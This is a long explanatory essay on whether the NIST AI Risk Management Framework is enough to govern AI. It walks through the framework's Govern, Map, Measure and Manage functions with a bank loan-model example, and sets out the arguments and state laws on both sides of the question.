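# Are risk management frameworks such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework enough to govern AI?

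## What the NIST framework asks of organisations

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published it on 26 January 2023. It is meant to help organisations identify what could go wrong with an AI system, judge how serious that would be, and act on that judgement.

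Governing AI is a larger task, covering all the arrangements that determine which systems people build, on what terms they use them, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. People disagree about whether a framework like NIST's is enough for that task, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the document contains. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is 42 pages long and fairly plainly written.

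### Origin and legal status

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. But the Act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode a presidential veto of the defence bill containing it, according to the legal briefing *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The instruction, now in the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to work with public and private bodies on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress wanted standards and methods for developing and assessing such systems and reducing their risks. It also wanted common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety, privacy and bias, and it barred NIST from requiring anyone to use a particular technology product.

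The word "voluntary" comes from the statute, which gave NIST no authority to write binding rules. The same section of the U.S. Code lets the agency support research, produce datasets, help develop standards and set up testbeds, but gives it no power to inspect companies, license models or impose fines.

NIST drafted the framework in public. It issued a request for information, held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. According to the overview page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from business, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. Version 1.0, which NIST is now revising, is not specific to any industry or kind of AI.

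Even federal agencies have no general statutory duty to use the framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would create one. NIST issued the framework as a voluntary document, but other bodies, such as legislatures, can later make it mandatory.

### Risk and the three kinds of harm

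NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This includes spam filters and medical scanners as well as chatbots. NIST defines risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Those consequences can be good or bad, so the definition covers opportunities as well as threats, though most of the guidance concerns threats.

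NIST gives no formula for combining probability and size. Multiplying them is common, but it can give different kinds of risk the same score. Suppose one fault in a payment system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of costing $100,000, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $10 million. Multiplication puts both at $1,000 a year. A firm that could absorb the small loss but would go bankrupt over the large one has good reason to rank them differently, and NIST's definition allows this.

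NIST sets ranking aside in the most serious cases. Where severe harms are already occurring, or where "catastrophic risks are present", it says an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk. This is the closest the document comes to a prohibition. But NIST does not define "catastrophic", and it names no one outside the organisation to decide when development and deployment should stop.

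The framework groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. Harm to people includes damage to an individual's rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and damage to society at large. An organisation can lose money, suffer a security breach, have its operations disrupted or lose its reputation. Ecosystems include the natural environment and large interlinked systems such as global finance and supply chains. The framework therefore asks organisations to consider harms well beyond their own losses, though this does not mean they can identify all of them.

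### The seven trustworthiness characteristics

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and takes several of their definitions from standards of the International Organization for Standardization. The examples below do not come from NIST.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the needs of its intended use, and it goes on performing without failure under the stated conditions | A tumour detector stays accurate on scans from the hospitals that use it |
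| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | A warehouse robot stops when a person steps into its path |
| Secure and resilient | The system resists unauthorised access and use, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events | A fraud detector keeps working after attackers try to corrupt its training data |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes | A benefits office tells claimants that software scored their claim and names the official responsible |
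| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means for the purpose at hand | A nurse sees which readings raised a patient's risk score and what the score implies |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by limiting observation and letting people control disclosure | A phone keyboard learns typing habits without sending messages to its maker |
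| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination, whether they arise in data, in institutions or in human judgement | A hiring tool does not mark down applicants for a gap in employment due to illness |

Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, because a system that fails at its job is not trustworthy, however private or secure it is. Accountability and transparency affect all the other characteristics. It is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is fair or secure, and harder to keep checking as it changes.

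NIST also distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability, which are often confused in everyday speech. If a bank refuses someone a loan, transparency means she can learn what happened, for example that software scored her application. Explainability means she can learn how the software reached the score, and interpretability means she can learn why it gave that result and what the result means for her.

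The AI RMF names qualities such as safety, reliability, privacy, security and fairness but contains no metrics for them, although it is commonly described as a set of metrics. NIST leaves both the choice of metric and the threshold for passing to "human judgment". Two hospitals could therefore follow the framework faithfully and produce fairness figures that nobody could compare.

The short list also omits accountability and transparency, which matters to the debate over whether the framework is enough. NIST names accountability among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and devotes a section to it, so the claim that NIST left it out is hard to sustain. A more precise complaint is that NIST never quite defines accountability or settles to whom an organisation owes it, though it says that accountability presupposes transparency and defines transparency at some length. The seven characteristics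 can also conflict, as when protecting privacy reduces accuracy.

### A loan model, from Govern to Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions for pursuing these qualities: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. They divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve, such as clear lines of responsibility. NIST states explicitly that these are not a checklist, and organisations may select the subcategories that suit their resources and, once they have some governance in place, carry out the functions in any order.

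A bank might want a model to screen loan applications. The model would estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, then approve the safest applications, refuse the riskiest and pass the rest to a loan officer.

Govern comes first for most users, and it concerns the bank more than the model. Under Govern 1.1, the bank identifies which laws apply, including those against discrimination in lending, and documents how it will comply. Under Govern 1.3, it decides how much risk management it needs based on its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept. Senior executives take responsibility for the decisions (Govern 2.3), so that a junior data scientist is not held responsible for a bad outcome. The bank also decides when a loan officer may overrule the model (Govern 3.2). If an outside vendor built the model, the bank needs policies for the risks of using that vendor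 (Govern 6.1).

The Map function involves understanding the setting. The bank writes down what the model is for, who will use it and whom it could help or hurt (Map 1.1). It determines and documents its risk tolerance (Map 1.5). It also records the model's knowledge limits (Map 2.2). For example, if nearly all the past borrowers in the training data had salaried jobs, the model's estimates for self-employed people deserve little confidence. The bank then estimates the likelihood and size of each impact it has identified (Map 5.1).

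The model can make two kinds of mistake, which complicates that last step. It can approve someone who then defaults, which costs the bank money and shows up in the accounts. It can also refuse someone who would have repaid, which deprives the applicant of a house or a business. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's own records contain almost no trace of the error. This gap shows why NIST tells organisations to draw on public incident reports and feedback from outsiders as well as on past use. Once the mapping is done, the bank should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

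If the bank goes ahead, it turns to Measure. It picks metrics for the most significant risks first and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). Internal experts who did not build the model, or independent assessors, take part in the assessments (Measure 1.3). The bank demonstrates that the model is valid and reliable (Measure 2.5) and that it is safe, with the remaining risk within the bank's tolerance (Measure 2.6). It evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results (Measure 2.11). It sets up a way for applicants to report problems and appeal against outcomes (Measure 3.3).

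Suppose the fairness test finds that the model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one neighbourhood and 45 per cent from another, and that differences in income explain only part of the gap. Once the bank records these results, it has met Measure 2.11. NIST does not say whether a 15-point gap is too large, or whether approval rates were the right thing to compare.

Thirteen of the Measure subcategories cover the evaluation of a system for trustworthy characteristics, and ten of those call for documentation. Only Measure 2.5 and Measure 2.6 set a standard for the system itself, as they ask the organisation to demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe. For privacy, NIST asks the organisation to examine and document the risk. For fairness, it asks for an evaluation and a record of the results, so an unfair system would satisfy the subcategory if the organisation had evaluated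 it and documented what it found.

It would not necessarily get through Manage, where the bank has to act on what it has found. Manage 1.1 calls for a decision on whether the model achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The bank then plans a response to each high-priority risk (Manage 1.3), and NIST lists four options. The bank could mitigate the neighbourhood gap by retraining the model or sending more cases to loan officers. It could transfer part of the financial risk, for example through a contract with the vendor. It could avoid the risk by dropping the model, and Manage 2.1 calls for considering alternatives that use no AI. The fourth option is to accept the gap.

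The framework allows an organisation to accept a risk. A bank can complete every step and launch the model unchanged if its risk tolerance allows a 15-point gap and its lawyers are satisfied. It would still have to document the remaining risk for the system's users (Manage 1.4). It would also need a way to switch the model off if results departed from the intended use (Manage 2.4), and it would have to keep monitoring the model after launch and provide for appeals and overrides (Manage 4.1). If a recession changed the pattern of defaults, the bank would return to Map and start again.

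The bank gains considerably from this process. A senior person is responsible for the decision, the gap is on record, and refused applicants have a way to challenge the outcome. But the process cannot supply the threshold at which the bank should stop.

### Profiles and the case of generative AI

The framework's 72 outcomes are general and give little guidance on any specific technology, so NIST provides for profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular setting. Use-case profiles cover an application such as hiring or fair housing, and cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies or activities that many industries share. A temporal profile compares present practice with a target. If the bank has no appeals process today and wants one by the end of the year, it can compare its current and target profiles to see what work it has to do.

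The best-known example is the Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It deals with systems that produce text, images, sound and video. President Biden had called for it in an executive order.

The profile sets out twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Some are that people could use a system to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, produce violent or hateful material, make abusive sexual imagery, spread disinformation or break into computers. Others arise without ill intent, including confabulation (confident but false output, or hallucination), harmful bias and overly uniform outputs, leaks of personal data, and people relying too much on a system or becoming too attached to it. The remaining risks are environmental damage,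 breaches of intellectual property, and third-party components of untraceable origin.

Each suggested action is tied to a subcategory of the main framework. Under Govern 1.3, for example, NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for performance, check them before approving deployment, and devise a plan to halt any system that poses unacceptable risk. Under Govern 2.1, it suggests that they protect whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety.

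If the bank added a chatbot to explain refusals to applicants, confabulation would be the obvious worry, since the chatbot might invent a reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The profile suggests that the bank set a minimum accuracy and test the chatbot against it before launch, but the bank would again choose the figure itself.

A profile makes the framework more specific about what to look for and what to do but, like the parent document, leaves the limits open. Its coverage is deliberately partial. The working group behind it concentrated on governance, tracing content to its source, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents, and many subcategories have no suggested actions.

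NIST also limited the profile to risks already supported by evidence, leaving out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. That rule was defensible for a practical manual, but it has held up better in some areas than in others because the evidence dates from mid-2024. On weapons, for example, NIST relied on studies which found that the language models of the time offered little help beyond an ordinary web search. Such a profile needs frequent updating to stay useful, and NIST said it would add risks in later versions. The next profile in preparation, however, covers a different area, AI in critical infrastructure, on which NIST released a concept note in April 2026, according to the project page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

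### The limits that NIST states itself

NIST acknowledges what the framework leaves to others, and some criticism of the document repeats these concessions. The most important is that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says an organisation should take its limits from existing law, regulation and professional or sector guidelines, and define a reasonable tolerance for itself where there are none.

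Because of this division of labour, the framework works best in mature fields, where others have already set some of the rules. A bank, for example, lends under detailed rules, and its regulators have views on what is reasonable, but a developer of a new kind of AI system may find no guidelines to adopt. NIST writes that as long as the question of tolerance stays unresolved, there may be settings where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable".

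The framework does not replace the law either. NIST calls it "law- and regulation-agnostic", meaning that organisations should be able to use it under any legal system. Under Govern 1.1, organisations should understand and manage their legal duties, but following the framework does not exempt them from any of those duties, and ignoring it does not by itself break the law.

Organisations need accountability, a supportive culture and the right incentives to manage risk, but NIST says that using the AI RMF alone "will not lead to these changes or provide the appropriate ...". Those have to come from senior leadership and perhaps from a change of culture across a whole industry. In 2023 NIST also had no measure of whether the framework made AI systems more trustworthy. It planned to evaluate this later and encouraged users to check their own progress in the meantime.

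### Three meanings of "sufficient"

People who disagree about whether the AI RMF is enough are often applying different tests. The example of the bank with the 15-point gap shows how much the answers can differ.

On the narrowest test, the framework is sufficient if it keeps risk within the organisation's own tolerance. The bank has decided how many bad loans, how many complaints and how large a gap between neighbourhoods it will accept, and NIST designed Govern, Map, Measure and Manage to help it stay within those limits. Whether they do is a factual question that the bank's records would largely settle.

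A more demanding test is whether the framework keeps risk at a level the public accepts. Applicants bear most of the harm of a wrongful refusal, but they had no part in setting the bank's tolerance. NIST mentions the level of risk acceptable "to organizations or society", but it offers no procedure for when the two differ. A bank may tolerate a gap that most citizens would find outrageous. It may also be more cautious than the public, as when its lawyers block a model that would have extended credit to people whom loan officers now turn away. To apply this test, someone with the standing to do so, whether a legislature, a regulator or a court, has to determine what level of risk the public accepts.

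The last test is whether decisions about AI are legitimate, meaning that those who make them can justify their authority to the people subject to it. Suppose that the bank closes the gap, the model makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers did, and surveys find the public content. An applicant could still ask questions that a lower error rate does not answer: what entitles the bank to let software decide who can buy a home, who chose the software's goals, and whom she can compel to reconsider.

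Under the NIST framework, everyone with a role in an AI system shares responsibility for determining whether AI is an appropriate tool for the purpose. Govern 5.1 provides for outside feedback, and Measure 3.3 provides for appeals. But Measure 1.3 has organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets a bank, for example, decide when to consult the people it judges.

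## The case that the framework is a sufficient base

Defenders of the AI RMF usually argue that it is a good enough base for governing AI, because organisations can start using it at once and legislators, courts and regulators can give it legal force later. Hardly any of them argue that it could govern AI alone.

Supporters differ in how much they expect of the framework. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, called it "a key step forward in addressing some of the issues" in its *BPC Statement on NIST AI RMF Launch*, which suggests that much remains for others to do. NIST presents the framework as flexible enough for organisations of any size or sector and able to adapt as AI develops, but concedes that it cannot supply incentives. In the most ambitious defence, Brookings' *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework plants a flag in the AI debate* (2023), a former leader at the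 Commerce Department, NIST's parent, writes that the lack of legal force "could be considered a feature, not a drawback", and expects the framework to spread through "soft power".

### A process that fits many systems

Suppose a legislature required every lender to compare its loan model's approval rates between neighbourhoods each quarter. The rule would be clear and easy to check, but it would do nothing about a chatbot that invents reasons for refusals, and it would make no sense for a tumour detector. The legislature would need a separate rule for each system and would have to revise these rules as the technology changed. Under NIST's Map function, the organisation works out whom its system could hurt and how badly, which is sensible in all three cases.

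The Brookings commentator also argues that a binding law must define precisely what it covers, because everyone it covers faces duties and penalties. The drafters of the EU's AI Act had trouble finding a definition that would include dangerous systems without burdening harmless software. NIST could address its framework to everyone because the framework carries no penalties.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) make the main scholarly argument for flexibility in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider fixed guardrails unrealistic for AI and prefer management-based regulation, in which the government requires each firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them, but largely lets the firm choose the measures. This approach is attractive where a firm knows its system far better than any regulator could.

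Coglianese and Crum's argument supports the form of the AI RMF better than its voluntary status, because management-based regulation requires a firm to have a plan. They also point out that a leash protects other people only while a human keeps "a firm grip on the handle". Under purely voluntary guidance, the company is left to restrain itself.

Industry groups like process-based rules too, at least in principle. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), lets people ask for human review of an adverse outcome. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written to Colorado's attorney general for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the draft rules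 were too prescriptive. But the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output, and not default to that output. A process standard can be quite demanding, and businesses that favour one may still dispute how much it requires.

Some evidence supports the claim that flexible guidance outlasts fixed rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026 before it had taken effect, while version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still current. However, the framework forbids nothing, so companies have little reason to fight it, and this may explain its survival as much as its design does.

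### The same questions for regulators, buyers and courts

A shared vocabulary is useful even to people who disagree about policy. In *NIST releases milestone AI Risk Management Framework to foster trustworthy AI ecosystems*, the World Privacy Forum expected the framework to harmonise basic definitions and workflows. If that happens, regulators, buyers and judges can ask a company much the same questions, and the company can prepare its answers once.

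The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, for example, lets the attorney general respond to a consumer's complaint by requesting a description of the system's purpose, the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, its known limitations, and the monitoring in place after launch. A company that had followed the AI RMF would already have most of this on file, under Map 1.1, Map 2.2, Measure 1.1 and Manage 4.1. The attorney general would still struggle to compare companies' figures, because NIST lets each company choose its own metrics.

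The Brookings commentator relies on the precedent of NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, which was also voluntary. The federal government and 20 states later required their own agencies to use it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, adopted it as a benchmark for sound practice. The commentator once thought broad federal cybersecurity legislation was premature, but came to believe that widespread adoption of standards and practices had created enough agreement to legislate. On this view, voluntary guidance lets people find out what works before the law requires it.

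NIST's Privacy Framework of 2020 had much less influence than its Cybersecurity Framework. By the time it appeared, European and Californian privacy laws were already in force and many companies had built compliance programmes around them. The commentator expected the AI RMF to spread as the Cybersecurity Framework had, because there were few established alternatives in early 2023. There are more now, so the same reasoning gives less reason for optimism. The Cybersecurity Framework also spread partly because governments required their own agencies to use it.

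### Responsibility, culture and outside feedback

Defenders can point to the Govern function, which covers culture and lines of responsibility, when some critics object that testing a model does not govern the people who run it. In Govern 4.1, NIST asks for policies that foster critical thinking and put safety first, and in Govern 4.3 for practices that help staff test systems, identify incidents and share information. At the bank, this could mean a channel for loan officers who notice odd refusals, and a named person with a duty to respond. NIST also asks, in Govern 5.2, for a way to incorporate outside comments into the design once someone has assessed them.

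Stanford Law School's *The Governance AI Life Cycle Core Principle* tagged every task in the AI RMF with principles from a list of 37 and found that more than half of the tasks depended on governance. This is one person's rough classification, but it suggests that NIST did not write the framework only for engineers.

The framework covers less than it appears to, though. Under Govern 5.1, an organisation should seek feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system, but those people could be its own employees. An organisation can also write a policy to encourage a culture of safety without showing that anyone's behaviour has changed.

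### Defences in state law

A legislature can give the framework legal weight without making it compulsory by protecting companies that follow it. The Colorado General Assembly tried this in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which regulated high-risk AI systems and gave companies an affirmative defence, a set of facts that defeats a claim if the defendant proves them.

To use the defence, a company had to discover and cure its violation as a result of user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to comply with the latest version of the AI RMF and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In place of those two standards, it could use another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated. A company that followed only the AI RMF would therefore not have qualified.

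No company could ever use this defence, because Colorado never implemented the original act, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirms in *A view from DC*. Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement has no framework defence and does not mention NIST. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the new act also drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirement to maintain a risk-management programme.

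Colorado has instead given people specific rights, which take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them. If software materially influences a lender's decision to refuse a loan, the lender must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision. This is awkward for the defenders, because Colorado's legislature had once used the AI RMF as a base and then chose a different one.

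Texas has a law in force that provides a legal defence based on AI risk management frameworks. Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on 22 June 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The defence names NIST's Generative AI Profile and also accepts any other nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk, which presumably includes the AI RMF itself.

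Lawyers describe this defence differently. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* lists substantial compliance with NIST as a separate safe harbour. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition of the defence for defendants that discover their own violations, and the statute's wording supports that reading. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing, state guidelines or an internal review, but the statute requires compliance with a framework only for internal review.

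Suppose an employee of a software company deliberately sets up a hiring tool to reject applicants of one religion. If an internal review uncovers this, the company has a defence provided that it substantially complies with NIST's profile. If its own testers uncover it, the company has a defence even if it doesn't follow the profile. If the company follows the profile faithfully but never discovers the violation, it has no defence of this kind.

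The incentive to adopt the framework is therefore weak in Texas, and other parts of the act weaken it further. The act presumes that every defendant took reasonable care, and the attorney general must allow 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The ban on discrimination covers only intentional discrimination, so the bank's 15-point gap between neighbourhoods would not by itself violate the ban.

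With any defence of this type, it is also hard to say when a company has complied, because organisations may choose among NIST's outcomes. The Texas act's definitions do not explain "substantially complies", so a court may have to decide how many outcomes, and which ones, a company can leave out.

### Contracts and reasonable care

A buyer can make parts of the framework binding by contract, without legislation. If the bank gets its loan model from a vendor, the contract can require the vendor to document the model's limits and test it for bias, and the bank can sue if the vendor does neither. The applicants benefit only indirectly, since they are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. Colorado's new act also limits what the parties can agree to, because it generally voids clauses that protect a developer or user of decision software from liability for its own unlawful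 discrimination.

The framework could also matter in an ordinary negligence case, where a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable organisation would have. The Stanford Law School article argues that courts listen to NIST and that its guidance can be the foundation for "legally reasonable" policies. An injured person's lawyer might ask why a company never demonstrated that its system was safe, as Measure 2.6 recommends, and a company with good records could cite the same subcategory in its defence. But the framework would be only one piece of evidence, and a company could follow it and still have been careless. The article cites no ruling in which a court relied on the AI RMF, so this use of the framework is more a prediction than an established practice.

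### The framework for bank examiners

Supervision can be more direct than a lawsuit because a supervisor can ask questions before anyone is harmed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026, along with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" (SI) has been the US administration's official name for all AI since September 2026 and does not imply superhuman ability.

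The new document fills a gap in the model risk guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve revised in April 2026. That guidance excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text or predictions) as too new and fast-changing, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The bank's loan-scoring model would fall mainly under the April guidance. The November framework is more relevant to the chatbot that explains refusals, or an agent that pays out approved loans.

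The OCC divides the examiners' work into sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. The matches with the AI RMF below are approximate.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Closest part of the AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Map 1.1, on purpose and users |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Map 5.1, on likelihood and impact |
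| Control | Human approval, data governance, privacy, legal compliance and cybersecurity | Govern 3.2, on human oversight, and parts of Measure |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Govern 2.3 and Manage 4.1 |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep critical services running | Manage 2.4, on switching a system off |
| Assurance | Evidence from testing, records, vendor checks and internal audit that controls work | Measure 1.3, on independent assessment |

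The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, with controls that could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by how much power to act it has given the AI and by how closely people supervise it, and less by how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. By this reasoning, the agent that pays out loans would need tighter controls than the chatbot, because the bank can correct a bad explanation more easily than it can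 recover money.

The OCC provides much more than the AI RMF on AI systems that take actions. Before launch, a bank may document who or what can invoke an agent, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. The OCC distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, where someone approves an action before it happens, from human-on-the-loop control, where someone watches and has the practical ability to intervene. It also considers agents from outside the bank, such as one a customer uses to deal with the bank. The OCC asks for less than NIST does on risk tolerance, since banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

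The OCC's opening sections cite the April guidance, the September executive order and the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, but not the AI RMF. That definition comes from the same 2020 act that ordered NIST to write its framework. But the OCC built on banking practice, and its instruction that banks should identify, measure, monitor and control risks uses a formula that bank supervisors had used long before 2023. The OCC's document is good evidence that a supervisor can work with flexible, process-based guidance, but much weaker evidence that a supervisor needs NIST's version.

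The examiners' framework is not binding either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves and that the OCC says it creates no enforceable standards. Its influence comes from the examiner's position. If an examiner asks who can suspend the loan agent and nobody at the bank knows, the examiner cannot treat that as a breach of the framework, but it may reveal a weakness under the rules on operational risk or consumer protection that the OCC already enforces.

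### Sufficiency or dependence

All of these routes rely on an attorney general, a buyer, a court or a supervisor to enforce the framework. When Colorado repealed its 2024 act, the AI RMF lost its place in the state's AI law, although the framework itself had not changed. A critic could reasonably conclude that the enforcers govern AI and that the framework is just a convenient text for them to cite.

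Defenders can reasonably reply that they called the framework a base, which is meant to be built on. Enforcers also need specific content to enforce. A law that requires "reasonable care" with an AI system gives a company little guidance on what to do, while the AI RMF includes suggestions on whom to put in charge, what to test and which records to keep. A legislature that adopts the framework also avoids repeating NIST's years of consultation.

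This reply answers the charge that voluntary guidance is useless, but it defends the framework together with an enforcer, not the framework alone. Even together, they may not set a limit on acceptable risk. The Texas defence depends on how a company found its violation and whether it followed a recognised framework. Neither condition determines how large a gap in approval rates is too large, and the OCC does not set that figure either.

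Lending is a favourable case for the framework's defenders, because the bank can take some of its limits from existing law. A company that sells AI companions to lonely people has far less law to draw on. If a legislature made the AI RMF compulsory for that company and did nothing else, it would have to write down how much emotional dependence it was willing to cause, but it could still choose the amount.

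## The case that the framework covers too much

Some critics want the AI RMF to cover less. They argue that a technical standards body should help organisations find and measure faults in AI systems, and should leave contested social questions to politics.

The White House adopted part of this view in America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. According to NIST, the plan directed the agency to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

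### The administration's reasons

The administration put this instruction in the plan's section on free speech and American values. It argued that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy should not interfere with free expression. It also wanted the AI systems the government buys to reflect the truth and not a social agenda. On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which treated DEI as a threat to accuracy. One of its examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

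These reasons fit some of the deletions better than others. If a government agency lists misinformation as a harm, companies may suppress lawful opinions as a precaution. It is harder to see how a reference to climate change restricts speech. The administration objected to that reference mainly because it regarded climate policy as an obstacle to building data centres and the power stations that supply them. That is a position in a political dispute, and it does not show that NIST should stay out of such disputes.

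It is also unclear how much the instruction would remove. The executive summary of version 1.0 contains none of the three terms, but in it NIST discusses "inequitable" outcomes, risks to the environment and the planet, and sustainability. NIST could keep all of this under a literal reading of the instruction but would have to remove much of it under a broad one.

Elsewhere in the framework, the clearest target for this criticism is Govern 3, where NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risk. In Measure 2.12, NIST asks them to assess the environmental impact of training and running models, which would include carbon emissions whether or not the framework mentions the climate. NIST deals with false information mainly in a separate document, the Generative AI Profile.

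### The argument for a technical framework

A better argument for a narrow framework, which people of any party could accept, is that NIST's expertise is in measurement. It can advise a hospital on how to check that a tumour detector is accurate, but it has no special knowledge of how much environmental damage is worth accepting in return for faster drug discovery. If one document covers both subjects, readers may defer to NIST's views on environmental trade-offs because they trust its expertise in measurement.

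A narrow framework might also last longer. Companies take years to build their procedures around a framework. If each new administration replaces its predecessor's concerns with its own, companies will have to keep rebuilding those procedures or will stop taking the framework seriously. Politicians of all parties want AI systems to be accurate and hard to hack, so a framework limited to such qualities would give them less reason to rewrite it.

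The framework's breadth also takes up staff time. A small software firm might have one person to spare for risk management, and if that person spends a week estimating emissions, they have less time to check whether the product leaks customers' data. This objection is weaker because NIST lets organisations choose among its 72 outcomes, but a large customer may insist on all of them.

The argument is stronger when legislatures attach legal consequences to NIST's documents. The Texas legal defence, for example, names the Generative AI Profile, which lists disinformation as a risk. A company that relies on the profile could therefore treat federal advice about false information as part of its legal protection.

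### The boundary of technical risk

It is hard to say which risks count as technical. NIST tried to separate the technical from the non-technical in its first draft of the framework, in March 2022, by sorting the qualities of trustworthy AI into three groups. It classed accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience as technical characteristics, which designers control directly and can measure by standard methods. It classed explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias as "socio-technical", because they depend on how people use and perceive a system. It classed fairness, accountability and transparency as guiding principles that reflected society's values.

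NIST had dropped this division by the final version. Hardly anyone wants a framework confined to the draft's technical group, because it would have left out safety and privacy. Version 1.0 describes all AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", meaning that their risks depend partly on who operates them, where, and alongside which other systems. For example, a tumour detector that misses one cancer in twenty may be safe in a hospital where a radiologist also reads every scan, but dangerous in a clinic without one. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference in risk.

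Some commenters on the 2022 draft made a narrower complaint, that it emphasized bias too much. The final text partly supports this. In the executive summary, NIST warns that AI systems without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and says that proper controls can reduce inequitable ones. It gives no similar warning there about accidents or cyberattacks. The rest of the framework is more balanced. Fairness is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, is one of thirteen subcategories on evaluating those characteristics.

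Much of the work on bias is also ordinary engineering. Suppose that 90 per cent of a bank's loan applicants have salaried jobs and 10 per cent are self-employed. If the bank's model predicts repayment correctly for 97 per cent of the salaried applicants and 77 per cent of the self-employed, its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. A bank that reports only the overall figure will not notice that the model works badly for the self-employed. Any competent statistician, whatever their politics, would want to split the results by group.

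A narrower framework might therefore keep statistical bias, such as a shortage of data on some group, and leave out bias that comes from institutions. But the causes are often connected. If a bank closed its branches in one neighbourhood decades ago, it will have few past borrowers from there, and its model will make poor estimates for current residents. An engineer who does not know about the closures may see only a shortage of data and try to fix it by collecting more records of the same kind.

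Most of the disputed subjects have a part that engineers can measure and a part that they cannot settle:

| Subject | What an organisation can measure | What measurement cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (Measure 2.11) | Differences in error rates or approval rates between groups | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable |
| False information (Generative AI Profile) | How often a chatbot contradicts well-established facts | Who should rule on claims that the public disputes |
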